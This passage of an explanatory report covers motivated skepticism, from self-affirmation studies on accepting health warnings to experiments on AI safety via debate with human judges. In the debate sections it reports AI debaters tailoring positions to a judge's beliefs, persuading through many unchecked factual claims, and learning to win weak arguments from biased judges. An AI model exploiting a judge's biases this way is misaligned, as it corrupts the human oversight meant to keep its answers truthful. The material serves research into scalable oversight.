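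The confederate's result, by contrast, was real evidence from the student's point of view, but its meaning depended on what she already believed. The student in the earlier example thinks the saliva test is equally likely to be 95% accurate or worthless, and knows that 5% of people have the deficiency. Her own positive result should lower her confidence that the test is accurate to 16%. If the stranger beside her also tests positive, it should fall to 3%, because an accurate test would rarely give two positives in a row. If the stranger tests negative, it should rise to 26%. A student who has no idea how common the deficiency is could conclude that many people have it, which would make her own result more believable. Croyle and Hunt's findings about concern and intentions do not show whether their students trusted the test more or less.

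### Self-affirmation

Self-affirmation means reflecting on something one values about oneself or one's life. In a typical experiment, people choose their most important value, such as honesty or friendship, and write about why it matters to them. A control group writes about why a value unimportant to them might matter to someone else. Both groups then read the threatening information.

The psychologist Claude Steele's theory of self-affirmation holds that people are strongly motivated to see themselves as rational, decent and sensible (Harris and Epton, 2010). If a drinker is warned that alcohol endangers her health, the warning also implies that she has been foolish, and she can avoid that conclusion by rejecting the warning. If she has just been thinking about what a loyal friend she is, one criticism should matter less to her, so she can more easily consider whether it is true.

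Thinking about friendship can affect what someone believes about alcohol. Kunda describes a similar effect in experiments where people chose to do something with foreseeable bad consequences. They usually changed their opinions to fit what they had done, but not if they had an unrelated reason to conclude that they were not fools.

Sherman, Nelson and Steele (2000, *Do Messages About Health Risks Threaten the Self?*) ran an early test using an article linking caffeine to breast cancer. They found that women for whom the article was highly relevant rejected it more than other women did, and that self-affirmation made participants less defensive and more accepting.

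Most later studies also used articles, leaflets or films about a risk in general. *The impact of self-affirmation on health-behavior change* (2015) is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of 144 experimental tests. The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores typically vary.

| Outcome | Tests | Participants | Average effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
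| Accepting the message | 34 | 3,433 | 0.17 | 0.03 to 0.31 |
| Intending to change | 64 | 5,564 | 0.14 | 0.05 to 0.23 |
| Changing behaviour | 46 | 2,715 | 0.32 | 0.19 to 0.44 |

An effect of 0.17 is small. A randomly chosen affirmed person would be more accepting than a randomly chosen unaffirmed person about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if affirmation did nothing. An experiment would need about 1,100 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. Pachu, Webber and Strachan (2024) found that affirmation had no effect on how 88 students responded to warnings about sitting too much, but with so few participants, this is only weak evidence against the method.

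Surprisingly, the effect on behaviour is the largest. If people changed their behaviour because they had accepted the message, the effect on behaviour should be smaller than the effect on acceptance, since many people accept advice and never follow it. A smaller meta-analysis, *Self-affirmation and responses to health messages*, found about the same effect on intentions (0.26) as on behaviour (0.27), but studies with a larger effect on one did not tend to have a larger effect on the other. So affirmation may change behaviour in some way that has little to do with believing the warning. Alternatively, the behaviour studies may have happened to include more results that were large by chance.

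### Would it work for a diagnosis?

Affirmation may be less useful for risks that people did not choose. Someone who reads a leaflet about drinking can usually blame herself for the risk, but nobody chooses to lack an enzyme, so an unwelcome TAA result may frighten a student without making her feel foolish. *Effects of Self-Affirmation and Self-Efficacy Cues on Responses to PFAS Risk Information* (2025) raises this possibility for PFAS, industrial chemicals that people mostly take in without choosing to. In that study, messages that told people they could do something about the risk did reduce defensiveness, which fits the idea that bad news is easier to accept when a treatment exists.

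But affirmation did have an effect in three studies of TAA deficiency by Jennifer Howell and James Shepperd. In each, about 100 students watched a video about the deficiency, completed an online risk calculator and chose whether to see their result. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-affirmation May Break Down Resistance to Medical Screening*, fewer students avoided the result if they had first written about how they showed a trait they valued. In the third study, unaffirmed students avoided it almost twice as often when told that there was no effective treatment, while affirmed students seldom avoided it either way. However, these students had not yet received any bad news, and someone willing to see a result may still not believe it.

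In *Self-affirmation moderates effects of unrealistic optimism and pessimism*, Klein, Lipkus and colleagues studied a situation closer to that of a patient with a test result. They told people who were overdue for bowel cancer screening about their own risk. Some also received threatening information about how their risk factors compared with other people's, and some of these did a self-affirmation exercise first. Among people who had underestimated their risk, the threatening comparison reduced interest in screening when it came alone but increased it when it followed the exercise. Among people whose estimates had been realistic or too pessimistic, self-affirmation was associated with less interest.

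The exercise helped the people who most needed to take their risk seriously. The rest lost interest in screening, which was not an improvement, because everyone in the study was overdue for it. Interest in screening is also only an intention, and someone can intend to be screened without believing the risk estimate.

Affirmation can also backfire for people with low self-esteem. *Understanding self-affirmation effects* reports an experiment in which 422 people read about excessive drinking. When they affirmed themselves, those with high self-esteem felt less discomfort and accepted the message more, but those with low self-esteem felt more discomfort. A clinic that gave every patient the same affirmation exercise could make some feel worse.

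### More accurate or only more compliant?

A measure that makes people readier to accept unwelcome results may make them more accurate, meaning that they accept correct results and reject incorrect ones, or just more compliant, meaning that they accept more of what they hear. In most studies of self-affirmation it is hard to tell which happened, because the researchers used sound information that people ought to accept.

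A weak message is a better test of whether affirmation only makes people compliant, because if it did, affirmed people should find the weak message more persuasive too. Ferrer, Harris and colleagues (2011), in *Feelings of vulnerability in response to threatening messages*, first gave women who drank alcohol a strong message linking it to breast cancer, and affirmed women felt more vulnerable than others. They also gave some caffeine drinkers a message based on less reliable evidence. Affirmed women who read that message felt less at risk and were less inclined to cut down.

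*Calibrating the Response to Health Warnings* reports a similar pattern for personal relevance. In this experiment, 165 women who ate seafood read an official brochure about mercury. Affirmation generally reduced concern among women who seldom ate seafood. Among those who ate it often, affirmation increased concern in defensive women and reduced it in the others.

The evidence is less clear when nobody knows how much concern is right. Good, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Open-mindedness can decrease persuasion amongst adolescents*, told 16- to 18-year-olds that they risked heart disease unless they exercised for at least an hour every day. Only two of the 125 recruits already did so. Among those who managed an hour on at least 3.3 days a week, affirmation (writing about their best qualities) made the message less persuasive. Good and colleagues consider this reasonable, since the evidence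 for that target is debatable, but they also mention that affirmation can make people more confident in what they already think. These active teenagers may have judged the advice fairly, or they may just have felt entitled to ignore it.

Affirmation also seems to lose some of its effect when people understand its purpose. *Affirmed yet unaware* (Sherman et al., 2009) found weaker effects when participants learned that the exercise was meant to boost self-esteem or might influence how they judged threatening information. A clinic that is open with patients about why it uses the exercise could therefore make it less effective. Explaining a test's false positive rate doesn't have this problem, because the explanation itself is what helps.

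Urging people to be careful because the stakes are high may not help. Kunda suspected that someone who wants a particular conclusion, and would face serious consequences for being wrong, might work harder to justify that conclusion. Nobody had seriously tested this idea by 1990.

### Easing the threat or improving the evidence

The kidney screening example shows why the difference between accuracy and compliance matters. Of 2,000 people tested, 95 get a true positive and 95 a false one. Suppose 60% of people with a positive result accept it, and reassurance raises this to 80% whether the result is true or false. Alternatively, the clinic could retest everyone who tests positive, using a second test whose errors are independent of the first's, and tell only those who test positive twice that they are probably ill.

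| What the clinic does | Ill people who accept | Healthy people who accept | Accepted results that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 57 | 57 | 50% |
| Reassures people | 76 | 76 | 50% |
| Retests them | 54 | 3 | 95% |
| Retests, then reassures | 72 | 4 | 95% |

Reassurance alone persuades 19 more ill people and 19 more healthy ones to accept the result. It could still do more good than harm here, because untreated disease was three times as bad as needless treatment in the earlier example. If only 1% of the people screened were ill, the same reassurance would persuade about four more ill people and 20 more healthy ones, and the harm would outweigh the benefit. Retesting sharply reduces the number of healthy people who accept a false diagnosis, even if it makes no one more willing to believe bad news.

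A clinic should therefore usually improve the evidence first, then make the result less threatening. But sometimes it cannot repeat the test, or a second test would carry risks. More evidence also adds little when the first result is already very reliable, as with a biopsy that two pathologists have examined. A patient who still refuses to believe such a result may need to hear about treatment more than about error rates.

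An experimenter could test whether easing the threat makes patients more accurate by repeating the 1998 study with false positive rates of 10% and 0.05% and having half the participants affirm themselves first. If affirmation improves judgment, it should increase trust in the reliable test but not in the unreliable one among participants who get bad news. If they trust both tests more, affirmation has only made them easier to convince.

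## Do judges of AI debates hold on to what they already believe?

Many judges do, even when they are wrong. In two experiments, people who gave a wrong answer before an AI debate still gave it afterwards more than half the time. People who started out right changed their minds much less often, so debate made judges more accurate overall. The researchers did not measure motivated skepticism, because they recorded only what the judges believed and didn't ask which answer they hoped was true.

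### Why make two AI systems argue?

Developers train AI systems partly on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the kinds of answers people prefer more common. This works only if people can recognize a good answer. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate for questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Someone who can't find the mistake in an AI system's long proof may still understand it when a second system points it out. If the first system denies that it is a mistake, the two can argue until they reach a point simple enough for the person to check.

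In a debate, two AI systems see a question and state their answers. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's errors. The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system that learns to win should learn to tell the truth.

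One of Irving and colleagues' examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose one system claims that there are 170 primes up to 1,000, when there are 168. It then has to split its total, and claims 95 up to 500 and 75 above. The second figure should be 73, so the other system challenges it, and the first has to split that range too. After about ten rounds, the dispute is over a single number, such as whether 989 is prime, and the judge can check that it equals 23 × 43.

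The judge doesn't have to count the primes, but must still decide the last disputed point on its merits. That is easy in arithmetic, where few people already have an opinion about whether 989 is prime. It could be harder if the point is whether a vaccine works, because the judge may already have an opinion about that.

### What if the judge already believes the false answer?

The 2018 paper has a heading about whether humans "believe whatever they want to hear", but the text under it is about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether it fits one's existing beliefs instead of by its logic. The students in Edwards and Smith's study showed something similar when they rated arguments against their own opinions as weaker.

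Debate is vulnerable to belief bias because it follows a single line of argument, which may rest on a premise that both AI systems accept but the judge doesn't. Suppose a judge believes that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. One system truthfully says that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other says that the government paid for research into them and gave up. The second answer is false, but it will seem more plausible to her, and she may reject the true one however well the first system defends it.

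Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, training judges, or avoiding questions that people judge badly. They also cite a finding that strong negative emotions reduced belief bias. Similarly, the students who attempted Wason's card puzzle did better when the rule threatened them. The AI systems would probably learn to influence the judge's bias, which would help if a bias is easier to weaken than to strengthen.

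To find out whether the second system helps, researchers compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer assigned by the experimenter. That answer is right about half the time. The judge can ask questions before deciding. She will be right about half the time if she always agrees with the consultant, and will do no better than before if she ignores it, so to improve she has to tell good arguments from bad ones.

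### Opposed beliefs about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested both methods on people with opposed beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 34 with mainstream views and 34 with skeptical ones. The skeptical group believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

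The judges assessed claims that experts had already checked against scientific articles, such as that pregnant women with the virus have a higher risk of severe illness. They first said whether a claim was true or false and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then argued for three rounds, either as both debaters or as the consultant, and the judges could ask questions. It could cite real web pages, including pages that spread misinformation. Afterwards the judges answered again. Debate and consultancy each had 448 sessions.

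| Judges' general views | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Skeptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate improved the accuracy of both mainstream and skeptical judges by about seven percentage points. Rahman and colleagues emphasize a benefit of 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for skeptical ones, but those figures compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy. The mainstream figure is larger mainly because consultancy misled those judges. The 4.7-point difference could be due to chance.

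Confidence followed a similar pattern. The researchers used a score that rises when judges become more confident in right answers or less confident in wrong ones. After debate, the score rose by 14.6 points for skeptical judges and 15.3 for mainstream judges. After consultancy, it rose by 6.9 points for skeptical judges, which could be due to chance, and fell by 12.6 for mainstream judges.

The experiment is a weak test of whether debate overcomes strong beliefs. The skeptical judges were right almost as often as the mainstream ones before the debates began, so their general views had little effect on how many claims they got right. For example, someone who distrusts masks can correctly say that homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. The researchers also grouped the judges by their views but did not separate claims that favoured the skeptical side from claims that favoured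 the mainstream one, so their figures can't show whether skeptical judges resisted a truth more when it counted against skepticism.

The comparison between the two methods is also flawed. All 68 judges did consultancy first, and the researchers then picked 51 for the debates who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. So the debate judges had more practice and were probably better at the task. These differences don't explain why they improved between the start and end of a debate, but less thoughtful people might not improve as much.

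### Beliefs about unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose topics that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules, exascale computers and supersonic aircraft. The earlier question about American policy in the 1970s comes from their experiment.

Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example, that humans have or have not developed supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the numbers of participants with true and false general beliefs roughly equal. Participants then chose between two specific statements, such as the two about American policy, and rated their confidence. In the debates, two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one specific statement in three turns of up to 100 words. Neither copy had information about the judge's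 beliefs.

The experiment had 507 participants in five conditions, and each person judged only one question by debate or consultancy. In one condition, people saw a consultancy. In the other four, they read a debate and then either answered the same question again, answered a different question on the same topic, discussed the debate with other participants, or discussed it with two AI models.

Among the 92 people who read a debate and answered the same question again, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

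In an appendix, Carro and colleagues divide the 92 debate judges by their general beliefs. The share who answered correctly rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among the 47 judges with true beliefs, and from 20.0% to 44.4% among the 45 with false beliefs. Neither change is statistically significant. Among the judges with false beliefs, 13 moved from the wrong answer to the right one and two moved the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time. But the result did not meet the stricter standard that Carro and colleagues set to allow for their many comparisons.

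With only 92 judges, an overall final accuracy of 57.6% is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing. The judges had begun below 50%, perhaps because the researchers had written the wrong answers to be plausible. Debate seems to have moved judges away from plausible wrong answers, but this experiment does not show that it made them more accurate than guessing. The improvement probably didn't come from judges guessing a second time, because guessers would have changed many right answers to wrong ones, and only four of the 92 did that.

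Some judges answered a different question after the debate, which tested whether their general belief had changed. For instance, after reading about the policy of the 1970s, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Remembering which debater won would not be enough, but a judge who now believed that supersonic airliners had existed could work out the answer. Accuracy rose from 31.3% to 47.9% among judges with false general beliefs and fell from 73.2% to 70.7% among those with true ones. Carro and colleagues think the benefit of debate carries over to related questions. That may be so, but accuracy in this condition was not significantly above chance either.

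### How often did judges give up a wrong answer?

Changes in average accuracy hide how many people held on to a wrong answer, because some judges were improving while others were getting worse. The published percentages make it possible to work out the numbers after debate:

| Judges | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, mainstream | 36 of 83 (43%) | 20 of 149 (13%) |
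| COVID-19, skeptical | 38 of 82 (46%) | 23 of 134 (17%) |
| Science, true general belief | 6 of 18 (33%) | 2 of 29 (7%) |
| Science, false general belief | 13 of 36 (36%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |

In every group, most wrong answers were still wrong after the debate. In the science experiment, judges with false general beliefs corrected their wrong answers about as often as judges with true ones did. The judges with false beliefs improved more on average mainly because more of them had started out wrong. Some of the numbers are very small, so the true rates could be quite different, but there is little sign that a false general belief made judges harder to correct.

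The table also suggests a limit to how much debate can help. If c is the share of wrong answers that become right and l is the share of right answers that become wrong, accuracy rises only when the judges' initial accuracy is below c / (c + l). This threshold is about 75% for the COVID-19 debates and about 77% for the science debates. At these rates, judges who started out 90% accurate would become less accurate. The rates would probably be better for such a group, since people who know a subject well should be harder to mislead, but these results don't show that debate helps well-informed judges.

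As with medical results, the surer a judge is of an answer, the stronger the evidence she should need to give it up. The COVID-19 results fit this, since after debate judges corrected 61.5% of the wrong answers they held with little confidence, 50.0% of those they held with moderate confidence and 33.3% of those they held with strong confidence. So some of what looks like stubbornness is what a careful judge would do, provided she had good reason to be confident.

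In the science experiment, judges with low confidence also gained more from debate than confident ones, by roughly four percentage points. But this difference was not statistically significant, no matter how the researchers divided the groups.

### Does a majority vote help?

Carro and colleagues tested one of the remedies from the 2018 paper by combining the answers of three judges who had seen the same debate. The majority answer was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the post-debate figure to 65.3%.

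A majority vote can cancel individual mistakes, but it helps much less when most of the judges share the same mistake. In groups where at least two of the three members held a false general belief, the majority's accuracy rose from 19.4% to 41.7%, so it was still wrong more often than right. Discussing the debate with other people did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62%, but it raised average confidence from 65.8 to 71.1.

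### Giving way to a single adviser

Judges who heard only one side changed their minds more often, and not always for the better. In the COVID-19 consultancies, they switched answers in 60% of sessions where the consultant argued against their first answer and 14% of sessions where it agreed. Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often provoked resistance, but when the consultant disagreed, judges still switched more often than not.

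When the consultant opposed them, judges gave up their wrong answers more often (75%) than their right ones (51%). The skeptical judges were harder to mislead, giving up 39% of their right answers, compared with 61% among mainstream judges. One possible reason is that people who distrust official advice also distrust a confident AI system, although the experiment didn't test this.

The science experiment had a similar result. After consultancy, 16 of 39 wrong answers became right and 18 of 41 right answers became wrong, so consultancy changed people's answers without making them more accurate. It also raised their average confidence from 57.4 to 73.4. Debate improved accuracy but raised average confidence less, from 58.2 to 67.9.

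Judges also have beliefs about the AI system itself. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people difficult questions and told them that an AI model was usually but not always right. The model, a version of GPT-4, answered 75% of the questions correctly. People estimated the probability of each answer before and after talking to the model. Half of them first read its arguments for both answers, which resembles a debate without rebuttals.

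Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In a separate study, Recchia and colleagues found that people who checked the model's answers online became more confident in them even when they were false. These judges may have found it hard to give up the belief that the AI system is usually right.

Debaters could also exploit what a judge believes. In an earlier paper, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025), Carro and several of the same colleagues found that AI models tended to choose the position that suited a description of the judge, even when they had favoured the other position beforehand. The debaters in the two human experiments knew nothing about the judge's beliefs, and a debater that did might defend the judge's mistake more skilfully.

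### Language models as judges

AI models can also judge debates, with mixed results. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to imitate people with the backgrounds and beliefs of their human judges, and its accuracy after debate reached as high as 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for the humans. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4% and lowered that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall could be due to chance. When they instructed models to hold false beliefs, debate made some models more accurate and others less accurate. A model told to believe something may not hold the belief as a person would, so these results are weak evidence about human judges.

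### Belief without a known wish

People may want their beliefs about COVID-19 to be true. Someone who refused the vaccine has a reason to hope that it doesn't work, and someone who had it has a reason to hope that it does. People probably have no such wish about supersonic aircraft, since few would be upset to learn that Concorde carried passengers.

The COVID-19 judges corrected 45% of their wrong answers after debate, compared with 35% in the science experiment. If wishes made people cling to their beliefs, we might expect the COVID-19 judges to have corrected a smaller share. But this is weak evidence against an effect of wishes, because the experiments differed in many other ways. The COVID-19 judges could question the debaters, and the researchers had picked them for their thoughtful answers. Many may also have had no stake in a particular claim, such as whether men produce more antibodies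 than women. Neither team asked the judges which answer they wanted to be true.

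## Would a judge demand more proof from an AI that brings an unwelcome verdict?

A judge with a personal stake in the answer would probably demand more proof from an AI that brings an unwelcome verdict, but no published experiment appears to have tested this as of October 2026. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) came closest by showing that a debater's style can sway human judges, but those judges had no reason to hope that either answer was true. The other evidence is indirect and comes from research on messages from senders with a stake in the outcome, bad news delivered by algorithms, and persuasion by AI systems. Some of it suggests that the bias would mainly be less obvious, with the judge demanding too little proof from the AI arguing for the welcome answer.

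### What should a biased judge do?

Suppose Ben's second clinic sends him an unclear result, and he asks two AI systems to debate whether he has early kidney disease. After each round he can ask for another or give his verdict. If he behaves like the students who took the TAA test, he will probably keep asking for another round while the system arguing that he is ill is ahead. He will probably also look up more of that system's citations than its opponent's and rate it as less reliable, even if the two debaters are copies of the same model. If the system arguing that he is well is ahead, he will probably check less and stop sooner.

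*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes debates in which the judge decides when to stop, so researchers can count the rounds to measure how much evidence the judge wanted.

People may also take longer because they are surprised, though, as with the test strip. *What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of people who use AI to diagnose themselves, predicts that they will deliberate longer when the AI contradicts their first guess than when it confirms it. In an earlier experiment the study cites, people spent more time on each decision when a second opinion often disagreed with the AI's recommendation.

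### How far does a debate resemble a medical test?

Ben had to think of his own excuses when the first laboratory's letter came. In a debate, the system arguing that he is well supplies them, which could make doubt easier, since doubting seems to take effort. Penn State reports a 2026 study of a similar situation, in which an AI assistant gave a second opinion during a medical consultation. People found the doctor more credible and the diagnosis more certain when the assistant agreed with the doctor, and less so when it disagreed.

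In a debate, the opponent also attacks the welcome answer, whereas people rarely challenge a welcome test result. Anna put her letter in a drawer, and nobody asked her to reconsider it. If she had been judging a debate, one of the systems would have argued against her good news. Debate could therefore reduce or increase the bias, depending on whether judges give both sets of objections equal attention.

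A patient who doubts a bad result can leave the matter open, but a judge has to pick one of two answers, so rejecting the unwelcome one means accepting the welcome one. A biased judge may therefore decide for the welcome side after the first round instead of asking for more. A researcher who only counted rounds would mistake her for someone who is easily satisfied.

The prediction applies only to judges with a stake in the verdict, such as a patient judging advice about her own health, or an engineer judging whether the AI system her company hopes to sell next month is safe. Many judges have no stake, as in the debates about supersonic aircraft. A small stake might be enough, since people in Ditto and Lopez's card study asked for more evidence against a student just because they liked him.

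Finally, unlike a test strip, a debater is rewarded in training for winning, so a judge has good reason to be suspicious of what it claims and what it leaves out. This reason applies equally to both debaters, but a judge who wants one of them to be right may remember it only when listening to the other.

### When suspicion itself leads to bad news

In *Motivated Skepticism*, Hagenbach and Saucet (2022) studied how people read messages from a sender who gains if they reach a particular conclusion. In each game, a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and sent a message about it to a receiver, who earned more for a guess closer to the number. The sender could not lie but could be vague, for example by sending "1, 2 or 3".

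Suppose the sender earns more if the receiver guesses a low number, and sends the message "1, 2 or 3". The receiver should be suspicious. A sender who had seen a 1 would have said so, and one who had seen a 2 would have said "1 or 2", so the number is probably 3. Hagenbach and Saucet call this the skeptical guess. They use "skepticism" to mean assuming that an interested sender is vague for a reason, which is narrower than its meaning in research on medical tests.

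The number had no meaning for some receivers, but for others it was their own rank on an intelligence test in a group of five, where 1 was the best. For the receivers who were ranked, the skeptical guess in the example is bad news, because it means they probably came third rather than first. In other games, the sender earned more if the receiver guessed a *high* number. A sender who says "3, 4 or 5" in such a game has probably seen a 3, so the skeptical guess is the most flattering of the three.

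Hagenbach and Saucet scored each guess after a vague message from 0 to 1, where 1 means fully skeptical. The average scores for the 200 receivers were about as follows:

| The sender gains from | Number with no meaning | Receiver's own rank |
|---|---|---|
| A low guess (flattering if it is a rank) | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| A high guess (unflattering if it is a rank) | 0.64 | 0.69 |

Receivers were less suspicious of a sender who wanted them to think well of themselves than of a sender with the same incentive but a meaningless number, and this drop, from 0.58 to 0.47, is statistically significant. They were not clearly more suspicious of a sender who wanted them to think badly of themselves, since the rise from 0.64 to 0.69 is not statistically significant.

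This complicates the simple prediction about debate. The sender who gains from a flattering guess resembles a debater arguing for the welcome answer, and the other sender resembles one arguing for the unwelcome answer. If judges behaved like these receivers, they would still favour the welcome side, but mostly by being too easy on it. They might be little more suspicious of the debater with the unwelcome answer than a judge with no stake would be. An experiment that compared only welcome and unwelcome verdicts could not show whether judges were too easy on one side or too hard on the other.

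To explain the missing half of the effect, Hagenbach and Saucet suggest that receivers may already have been as skeptical as they could be when the number meant nothing. A score of 0.64 leaves plenty of room on the scale, so the limit would have to be people's ability to work out what the sender is trying to do. That is plausible, since receivers who did better on the intelligence test also made more skeptical guesses.

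Prior beliefs are less likely to explain the leniency here than in the saliva experiments. Hagenbach and Saucet asked receivers beforehand how well they thought they had done, and report that confident receivers sticking to their prior beliefs did not explain the result. Receivers also made the skeptical guess less often when it pointed to rank 4 or 5 than when it pointed to rank 2 or 3, as one would expect if they were avoiding an unpleasant conclusion.

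The published abstract adds two models of how this could happen. In Hagenbach and Saucet's first model, the receiver reaches the skeptical conclusion and then adjusts her belief to a more comfortable one. In the second, she reasons in steps, and her wishes affect how many she takes. The second model is close to the idea that people stop examining evidence when they like the conclusion they have reached.

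In Ben's debate, the system arguing that he is well might write that most people with his reading turn out to be healthy. If the true figure were 90%, the system would presumably have given it, so the figure may be little more than half. Ben would rather not draw that conclusion. Hagenbach and Saucet's receivers had nobody to point out what the sender had left out, but Ben's other debater can demand the figure. Debate may therefore be better at correcting leniency towards good news than harshness towards bad news.

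### Is bad news easier to take from an algorithm?

People sometimes take bad news from an algorithm about as well as bad news from a person, or better. They tend to like good news less when it comes from an algorithm. If debates worked the same way, a judge would favor the welcome verdict less with AI debaters than with human ones.

Yalcin, Lim and colleagues (2022), in *Thumbs Up or Down*, ran ten studies of how people react to decisions about themselves, such as whether a company accepts their application. People reacted less positively to a favourable decision if an algorithm, rather than a person, had made it. Who or what had decided mattered less when the decision was unfavourable. Stefano Puntoni, one of the researchers, explains in Knowledge at Wharton's *How Do Customers Feel About Algorithms* that people find it easier to see a good decision as reflecting something about themselves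 if a person made it, but after a bad decision they protect their self-worth by blaming the decision-maker, human or not.

Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found a clearer advantage for AI. When an offer was worse than expected, such as a ride home at three times the price of the ride out, customers were more satisfied and more likely to buy if an AI system made the offer. When an offer was better than expected, they responded more positively to a person. Garvey and colleagues think this is because people don't usually think of a machine as selfish or kind, so they don't resent its bad offers or feel grateful for its good ones. Customers thought more humanlike machines had stronger intentions.

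A debater may not get this benefit, because it is openly trying to win and its fluent arguments may make it seem more like a lawyer than a pricing system. Satisfaction with an offer is also different from belief. Someone can resent a high price without doubting that it is the price, and Ben could resent a verdict and still believe it.

The American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* summarizes five studies by Piotr Gaczek and colleagues. People were less willing to follow a recommendation from AI than from a human, particularly when the news was good and their symptoms did not need medical care. They also trusted this diagnosis less when it came from AI, especially if they worried a lot about their health.

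This seems to contradict the idea that people are easily satisfied by good news, but the consequences of a mistake could explain part of it. Following an AI system's mistaken advice to stay at home may mean missing a serious illness, while an unnecessary visit to the doctor wastes an afternoon. If people think that AI makes more mistakes than doctors do, they should be especially careful with its good news. An anxious patient may also not fully welcome being told "you need no care", because she wants somebody to examine her.

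More recent studies have mostly looked at how people react to AI in medicine in general, without comparing good news with bad:

- In a randomized survey experiment, *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients' Trust* (2025), people trusted a doctor less when they heard that the doctor used AI. They trusted doctors most when the doctor explicitly refused to use it.
- In the focus groups behind *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics* (2026), only one participant said that they would trust an AI finding and follow the treatment it called for. Participants wanted an independent assessment from a physician.
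- Mayer, Swysen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of simulated artificial intelligence in medical consultations*, had a physician give invented bad news to 163 healthy people. Some believed that the physician was an AI system, although a person was controlling it. They reported less stress than people who knew that they were talking to a human, and those who used a text chatbot remembered the least of what they had heard.

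The focus-group participants' demand for a second assessment looks like motivated skepticism, but they might want a physician to confirm good news from AI too. The lower stress among people talking to the supposed AI in Mayer and colleagues' experiment is also ambiguous. People who found the consultation more credible were more stressed, so some of those in the AI group may have been calm because the situation seemed less real.

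People also have a particular excuse for rejecting a verdict when it comes from an AI. *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* (2026) mentions a proposal by Chiara Longoni and colleagues that people resist medical AI because they think it overlooks what is unique about them. That objection is sometimes fair, but a judge could raise it against an unwelcome verdict and forget it when the same system gives a welcome one.

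### Could a more persuasive debater overcome the doubt?

AI systems can now persuade many people who initially disagree with them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, including 56 elite competitive debaters. In written conversations about British policy, AI shifted people's agreement 4.6 percentage points more than the elite debaters did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

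Some of these people presumably wanted their original opinion to be true, so a strong enough debater could probably persuade a reluctant judge to accept an unwelcome answer. But the AI systems had no opponent. In a debate, both sides become more persuasive as the models improve, and a judge who leans towards the welcome answer may still lean that way after hearing two excellent cases.

AI was so persuasive because it made many checkable factual claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12, and its advantage over elite debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People also seemed largely unable to spot the false ones, since the share of inaccurate claims had almost no connection with whether listeners thought their partner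 had made things up.

Suppose each of Ben's two debaters makes 37 claims. He can't check all 74, and he will probably check the ones offered as evidence that he is ill. If a tenth of the claims on each side are false and he checks 20 on one side and none on the other, he should find about two mistakes, all made by the system he hopes is wrong. The mistakes would be real, but that system would wrongly seem less reliable than the other. A limit on length would help, because he could check most of what each side wrote.

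Long, fast messages might also weaken his doubt. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI may have given people less chance to think of counterarguments, much as distraction made people less critical of bad news in the 1998 experiments. This would make an unwelcome verdict easier to accept, whether or not the verdict was true.

After five to ten months, AI's average effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This decline matters to Ben, who might accept the verdict today and by next summer go back to thinking he is healthy, but it matters much less when developers use debate for training, because they use the verdict the judge gives at the time.

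### What would biased judges teach the debaters?

Because training rewards whichever debater wins, judges who accept weak arguments for welcome answers will teach debaters to make them.

The earlier threshold example gives an idea of how much this could matter. A lopsided judge again needs a lead of one clue for the welcome answer and three for the unwelcome one, while an even-handed judge needs two for either. The table shows how often a false answer would win, first with the same clues as before and then with weaker ones:

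| Share of clues that are right | False welcome answer, lopsided judge | False unwelcome answer, lopsided judge | Any false answer, even-handed judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 32.5% | 2.5% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 58.5% | 12.3% | 30.8% |

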